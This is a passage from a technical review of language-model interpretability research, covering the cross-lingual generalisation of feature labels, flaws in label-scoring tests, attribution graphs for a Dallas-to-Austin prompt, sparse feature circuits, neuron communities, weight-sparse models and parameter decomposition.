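An agent tests only the cases it generates, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examines missing cases in other languages. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without losing information. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked, ran them through Gemma 3 27B, and looked at which features of a public dictionary were active at the last token.

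He kept features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, not grammar or spelling. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. These are the percentages of cases in which it wasn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
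| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase.

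Part of that gap comes from the design, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian, so he treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison of the two alphabets avoids this problem because the words and meaning are identical and neither version was used to select the features. Even so, at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in the training data, which would explain the order of the results.

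Calling "Olympic athletes" a wrong label would be unfair. Labels from two different models gave the same pattern, so the limitation seems to be in the features. Another feature may have been active in place of the missing one, but Karne didn't check. Still, someone who used a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a chatbot would have no warning that it might miss more in Serbian than in English. They would have to think of comparing the two languages themselves and find sentences to test.

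### High scores without reading the label

Heap and colleagues had shown that features from an untrained model can get good label scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a program can get good scores without a label. He examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The software had cut each activating example to 17 tokens around the one with the strongest activation, and in 91% of these examples that token was exactly in the middle. The middle token was therefore nearly always marked in activating examples. In the other examples, the marks were at fixed positions that almost never included the middle.

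Chen wrote a rule that returns yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label or the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels.

The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If non-activating examples were instead marked at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But another rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. It works because non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

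Chen found a similar flaw when testing the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software. The software always marked the same position in non-activating examples, and a rule that used this position scored 0.978. It also chose the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

OpenAI's original simulation data also contain a cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else averaged a score of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. The rule's score shows how well one can do by knowing only which texts activate a neuron, and not which words.

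There is little evidence that language models exploited the cues in the fuzzing tests. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models mostly gave the right one. Chen also tested whether cropping the excerpts changes which features look most interpretable, using a commercial model called Jev as the simulator. Jev's scores were higher on the cropped excerpts than on ordinary text, but the order of the features was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Published rankings of features may therefore still be sound, but the size of a score, such as 0.84, means little unless one knows what a rule would score without using the label.

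The labels do contain information. On ordinary text without the position cue, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Shuffling the labels is an easy control that any labelling project could report.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models now both write and grade the labels, and built a program that brings people back into the process. For each feature, a person sees 20 activating examples, labels from three explainers, and scores for each label. The person then decides whether the labels are good and, if not, whether they missed a pattern of spelling or grammar, missed a topic or tone, or had no coherent pattern to describe. A separate category covers pairs of features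 that divide one concept arbitrarily.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They each made 138 to 168 judgments, which a classifier extended to the rest of the dictionary. In the end, 45% to 51% of features were rated well explained. Most of the others had no coherent pattern, so a better explainer wouldn't help with them.

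One expert found a problem that scoring features individually could not have caught. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active only on "state". Each label looked fine by itself, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered every word starting with "sta" except "state". This is an example of absorption, which affects sparse autoencoders.

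To measure the quality of the judgments, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently judged the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. The researcher then decided the final answers. Kim and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines the share of a category's members that a method finds with the share of its assignments that are right, and weights all five categories equally.

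| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three experts plus their classifiers | 0.62 |
| One expert, own judgments only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Most of the jump to 0.62 came from replacing the classifiers' guesses with human judgments, rather than from discussion or voting. Every feature in the reference set had a judgment from at least one expert, so combining the three replaced nearly all of the guesses. The other 16,000 or so features have only guesses, and three experts would probably do much less well there.

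The reference answers are also one researcher's interpretation of the categories, not a ground truth. The experts disagreed about how strict to be. After the classifiers had extended their judgments, one expert's results had 70 features whose labels missed a pattern of spelling or grammar, and another's had 1,187. The errors in the automatic scores were more consistent. The scores classed 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained, whereas people were much better at recognising such features.

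### Picking out the odd example

A label might fail because the explainer is bad, even though a reader would easily see the pattern. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore propose leaving out the label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even if the person can't describe the difference.

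Their test shows five short excerpts. Four activate the feature and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. On 105 features from a small language model, people found it 64% of the time, and 78% when the four excerpts came from the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

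The people were Paulo and Belrose, who knew the method well. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, higher than the agreement between people and any of the label scores in Paulo's earlier study. Features also scored as somewhat less readable with the models than with the people, so the models weren't succeeding by spotting patterns that humans can't see. The highlighting may be a weakness. Random highlights often fall on words like "the", so a reader might pick the intruder because its highlights look arbitrary, without noticing what the other four have in common.

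The test resembles the experiments in which people chose between two photographs for a neuron in InceptionV1. Like those experiments, it has the limitation that readers can succeed without agreeing on what the feature means. This limitation is acceptable when comparing two ways of training a dictionary, because nobody needs to know what each feature means. But a researcher looking for the features for deception among 16,384 candidates still has to search by label.

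## The attribution graph for a question about Dallas

Even a well-tested label for a feature doesn't show how the feature contributes to an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

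### Replacing the neurons with features

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP layer and imitates what comes out, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

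aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷₗ is the imitation of the MLP output. E and D contain the encoder and decoder weights, and JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

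Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which doesn't match the original very reliably. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, on a test that left out tokens the original predicted easily or got wrong.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and corrects the transcoder's errors. These corrections make its output match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation.

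### Calculating the influences and pruning the graph

Once the attention patterns and a few scaling factors are fixed, the direct influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

influence = aₛ × wₛₜ

The activation of s is aₛ, and wₛₜ measures how closely what s writes to the residual stream matches what t reads from it, including what attention carries between tokens. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has three inputs:

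| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |

They add up to 3, which is the value the "Texas" feature compares with its threshold. Two thirds of it comes from "Dallas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every influence and divides by the total for each target, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If "Texas" provides half the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature provides 0.6 of the input to the output "Austin", the path from "Dallas" has a strength of 2/3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. With the normalized influences in a matrix A, the program adds up paths of every length by computing

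B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. It then keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 connections.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to balance completeness against readability. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For a prompt about an acronym, the default node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

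### Reading, naming and grouping the features

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and none comes with a reliable name. To label each feature, the researchers read examples of text that activated it and looked at which tokens it made more likely and what it was connected to. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Features near the input, which respond to particular tokens, and features near the output, which promote particular tokens, were mostly easy to label. The more abstract features in between took more work.

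The researchers then merged related features into groups called supernodes. The groups for the Dallas prompt included "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. This legal detail would matter for a question about Texan courts, but here the researchers needed only the feature's connection to Texas.

A group can be even more specific to its prompt. To complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the model used three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered. In a graph about basketball, they put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A supernode's name therefore describes what its features contribute to one answer, and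 it would often be wrong as a general label for each feature. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge this.

Finally, the researchers chose which paths to show. In one, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". In another, "capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues describe diagrams like this one as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They also noticed a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the probable next word, and they aren't sure what the feature is for.

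### Exchanging Texas for California

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They settled the labels and groups before measuring any results. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations.

Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

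For the exchange, they needed features for another state, so they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, made a second graph and found a "California" group in it. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Exchanges with other places also worked, although places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

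The answer "Sacramento" is the best evidence for an intermediate step. If the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas and Austin, swapping in another state's features shouldn't produce that state's capital. The effects on other groups are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their experiments almost have to confirm a direct influence between two features, because they keep the attention patterns fixed, which makes the effect linear. Only the indirect effects, further along a path, can really contradict the graph.

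The researchers also chose the strengths of the interventions largely by trial, often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and typically used the range of layers with the largest effect. The exchange therefore shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on them compared with the shortcut.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In another test, the researchers made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but diverged over later layers. A graph is thus more reliable about a single step than about a long chain of steps.

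### Hours per graph and the share that succeeded

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives "a few hours of human effort" even for prompts of tens of words. None of these estimates comes from a formal timing study.

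The estimate of one to two hours also applies to cases where the method works. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples, like the Dallas graph, are successes, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical prompt. This matters most to someone looking for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a good chance the method missed it.

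### What is missing from a graph

The largest gap comes from the fixed attention patterns. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When a story mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it came after "Aunt".

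The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed how the model came to write the letter B once it had selected that option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The researchers looked further and found three features that are active on correct options and crucial to the answer.

Error nodes can hide even more. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

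By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To find out why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin, so they had to suspect beforehand that familiarity with the name mattered.

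### The addition features that researchers mislabelled

The researchers could check their labels much more thoroughly for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling from ordinary examples. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labelled it as representing sums that end in 5, because a number ending in 5 came next in the text. Those sums always end in 5, so both labels fit, but if the mistaken label were right, the feature would also be active on 7 + 8.

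Even a convincing explanation of an intervention can match the result by coincidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such explanations with caution.

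They also worry about subjects less orderly than arithmetic. If people mix up features that represent sums, they will probably do worse with dozens of features for slightly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In the earlier paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used interpretations of features to change what a model does. They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their circuits contain sparse autoencoder features and error terms, and describe the model's behaviour over a set of texts instead of a single prompt.

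Ablating every feature in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from the gradient. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, removing the feature should lower the output by about 0.6. They mostly used a more accurate version that combines gradients at ten points between the original activation and its replacement.

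Here too, the circuit explained less because it had to be small enough for people to read. To study how the model chooses a verb in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like do/does", the researchers raised the threshold to limit the number of features. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and accounted for only about 21% of the model's performance on the task.

Their procedure for editing a classifier is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. A program then found the features that influenced the classifier, and a person judged which ones were irrelevant to the task. The researchers ablated those features and tested the classifier on balanced data. These are percentages:

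| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |

The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Agreement with gender fell to just above 50%, the rate expected if the classifier ignored gender.

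The method achieved this large gain without any examples of male nurses or female professors. The Grad-CAM researchers had to collect such examples to correct their classifier of doctors and nurses. SHIFT relies instead on a person's judgment of what the task should involve. A feature for feminine pronouns is easy to reject, but one for words like "midwife" would be harder because it carries information about both gender and profession. The person doesn't have to know about the shortcut beforehand, only to recognize it among the features. But Marks and colleagues had built this shortcut into the data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who had no idea what to look for.

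### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a task that Hanna and colleagues had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna's team had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely outputs, a program selected the 16 features with the strongest influence. The researchers then hand-picked those with particularly clear or interesting interpretations. They skipped merging features into supernodes.

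They looked at each feature's top-activating examples and at a grid that showed which final years the feature promoted for each starting year. The two often disagreed. The examples for the most influential feature behind the answer "18" suggested that it detects the later of several dates, even in Roman numerals. But in the grid, it mainly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another feature had an effect in the grid only when the starting year was 11, although its examples included many other numbers.

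Goodfire doesn't know why the two differ, but suggests it's because the grid shows each feature in isolation, whereas the examples come from the whole model running. Someone who read only the examples would have given the first feature a neater label than its effect on this task supports.

One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and its examples included the "and" in "pros and cons" and the "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Like the V shape that Cammarata saw in cats and cars, this is a theme someone found by looking at a list. One could test it by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model gets worse at completing both kinds of pair.

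The replication supports the claim that transcoders find relevant features without the earlier study's laborious experiments. The mechanism in the replication is less tidy than the one Hanna and colleagues found, and its narrow features look more like special cases than a general rule. Goodfire thinks selecting features over several prompts might give a cleaner result.

### How much of the work a program can do

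Programs already do most of the calculation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs of open models. It computes the influences, displays the graph for the user to annotate, and lets the user set features to chosen values. Neuronpedia hosts a browser version and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

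A program can also choose which behaviours to study. Marks and colleagues used clustering to find thousands of behaviours in a language model, then computed a circuit for each one automatically. This finds circuits rapidly and without constant human supervision, as Sawant and Krejčí say, but a person or another model still has to label the features in a circuit before it explains anything.

The transcoder itself does some of the grouping. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. However, the layer-by-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the simpler graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the simpler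 graph omits part of the mechanism.

Merging the remaining features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them by their decoder directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Decoder directions are the same for every prompt, whereas the right groups depend on the question. The three "digital" features belong together in an acronym because the word starts with D, but in a question about watches, the difference between their contexts might matter. Each feature's usual examples don't show that the letter D is relevant, so an automatic labeller would also need the prompt and the graph, and someone would still have to test its groups with interventions.

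## Six neurons for "an", and other small sets of working parts

The attribution graph about Dallas had so many nodes that researchers had to group them by hand. Other researchers have looked for sets of parts small enough for a person to read one by one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". The six are spread over six layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total.

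### How a program finds a group

The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, ran 10 million prompts through the model, mainly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematics. At the last token of each prompt, a program scored every MLP neuron:

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. As in the circuits that Marks and colleagues built, multiplying the activation by the gradient estimates the effect of removing the neuron. A neuron scores zero if it is inactive or if a small change in its activation would not affect p.

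The program kept the top five neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. It corrected for the fact that neurons often in the top five will sometimes coincide by chance. For example, two neurons that each make the top five on one prompt in 1,000 should coincide by chance on about 10 of the 10 million prompts. If they coincided on 200, the program linked them. A standard algorithm then divided the network of links into densely linked groups, called communities.

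The researchers ran this algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts. They also added about 500,000 prompts for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so existing knowledge partly guided the search.

### Removing the six, then keeping only the six

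Neurons can appear together without jointly causing anything, so the researchers tested each group by ablation. A group is necessary if setting its activations to zero changes the prediction a lot. It is sufficient if the prediction hardly changes when the researchers keep the group and the always-on neurons but set all other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero. They also checked that those layers mattered to the prediction, because otherwise any group would look sufficient.

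The researchers measured the changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is each token's original probability and q is its probability after the ablation. It is zero if nothing changes. Suppose the model originally gives "essential" a probability of 0.8 and "crucial" 0.2. If an ablation swaps these probabilities, the divergence is about 0.83. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.03. They required a divergence of at least 0.7 for necessity and at most 0.2 for sufficiency.

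These are the results for the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an":

| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the six neurons for "an" changed the most likely word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing them made little difference after "to give you an", where "example" is part of a common expression.

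The six neurons work as partial substitutes for one another. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues tried every subset of the group, with the other neurons in those layers still removed. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six and 0.68 with a single neuron from layer 14. Yet removing any one neuron from the full group, including that one, had almost no effect. Another group, which copies names from earlier in a text, depends heavily on one member. Removing that member raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

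Some group explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. In a smaller comparison using the one-layer standard, the real groups reached 9.9% and groups with shuffled members reached 2.9%, so the method does much better than chance. However, "explained" has a narrow meaning here, because attention and all the other layers ran normally during the tests.

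### Naming the group

The program groups the neurons, and the ablations test the group against thresholds that people set, but neither step names the group. For this group, the output was a list of neurons and 20,339 prompts on which the group passed the tests. Since 99.7% of those prompts end in "an", a person can see what they have in common much more easily than with the cat and car images.

The rest of the name takes more interpretation. KL divergence measures how much a prediction changed but not in what way, so someone had to read the predicted words before and after the ablation and notice the vowels. "Words starting with a vowel" could refer to letters or sounds. A researcher could find out which by ablating the group on prompts where the next word should be "hour", which starts with a consonant letter but a vowel sound.

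GPT-5.6 Terra labeled 5,281 other groups. It read up to 100 prompts per group, with the predictions before and after ablation, and chose from categories that people had written. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of these groups. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the groups explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. They kept the labels out of the causal tests, so a bad label can't affect the 10.3%.

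### A circuit with 12 nodes

Llama's training didn't require it to use small groups of neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in a way that largely forces them to. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

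The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry information between them) and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model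 then writes a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so the model should mistakenly write only one.

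Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their interpretation, because they used the circuit to predict an error they had no other reason to expect. Someone who knew only their label for the averaged signal, "nesting depth", would not have predicted the error.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them to match leading models. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model more likely to write the wrong mark, but they describe this work as preliminary.

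In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a language model could describe single weights without human help. They set a weight in a transformer to zero and gave the language model the passages where the transformer's predictions changed most. The language model then wrote 100 short programs, each specifying where the weight matters. A program passed if restoring the weight only in those places repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

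On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a program that reliably passed, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary small model. In a closer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model of the same design, the rates were 9.6% and 1.5%, respectively. On the text used to write the programs, Pythia-70M's rate was 12%, so most of its apparent successes didn't generalize. The programs specify when a weight matters but not what it does.

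### Eight active neurons at a time

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each token.

To measure how readable the neurons are, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label them and then take a detection test with 20 new examples per neuron. These are the average accuracies for 100 random neurons from each model:

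| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense model with equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model with equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the improvement is large, and it comes mainly from the limit on activity rather than the extra width. But the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. A person has fewer neurons to read for any one prediction but many more for the whole model. The researchers looked at 20 random neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud sounds.

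On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons reproduce 95% of that probability with all the others removed. Without those 11, the model retains about 20% of the original probability, so other neurons can partly produce the prediction. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached the same 95% standard, and the median size was 12.

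The model is mainly for testing other tools, because its true components are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared what each found with the real neurons' output directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. This supports the choice of transcoders for attribution graphs, though 0.709 is well short of 1.

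They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined parts of the body with expressions of time and verbs that follow "they". This shows that compression can produce superposition in a language model. The result doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning, since a model in ordinary training has no sparse network to imitate.

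### Splitting the weights

A model's activations change with each input, but its weights stay the same. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces that each do a small part of the computation. Each piece reads the incoming activations by taking their dot product with a direction v, then writes a direction u multiplied by the result.

Suppose one piece has v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), and another has v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1). With activations (3, 1), the first contributes (0, 6) and the second (1, 1), so the output is (1, 7). With activations (3, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so a researcher could remove it without changing the output.

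There are endless ways to split the same weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for a split in which the model needs few pieces at each token. A second network estimates which pieces are needed. The training then removes the others completely or partly, both at random and in the combination a search finds most damaging. Varying the removals guards against the common mistake of dismissing pieces whose effects cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output.

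The researchers applied this to a small language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each token. With only those pieces, the model performed about as well as it had after 12% of its training, so the split still loses a lot. But the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when the researchers increased the number available eightfold, whereas a sparse autoencoder would probably have split its features further.

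Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the fewest pieces that preserve this prediction when all others are removed. They found six, and with only those six the probability rose to 0.895. The six were also easy to interpret. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

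However, when a search set how much of each supposedly unneeded piece to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With a 150-piece circuit chosen to withstand this test, the probability was 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer by themselves, but in the full model other pieces have to suppress competing answers.

This is relevant to the six neurons for "an" because their sufficiency test also removes everything else at once. Removing those six did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in their layers, which suggests that some of the other neurons promote different answers. The test of the 12-node circuit for quotation marks has the same weakness, since the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at average values. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research on circuits.

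Their test can be too strict, though. A long enough search also breaks the full decomposition, and they don't think it would be desirable for a decomposition to withstand every search. Someone therefore has to decide how hard to search, and that choice affects whether the explanation has six pieces or 150.

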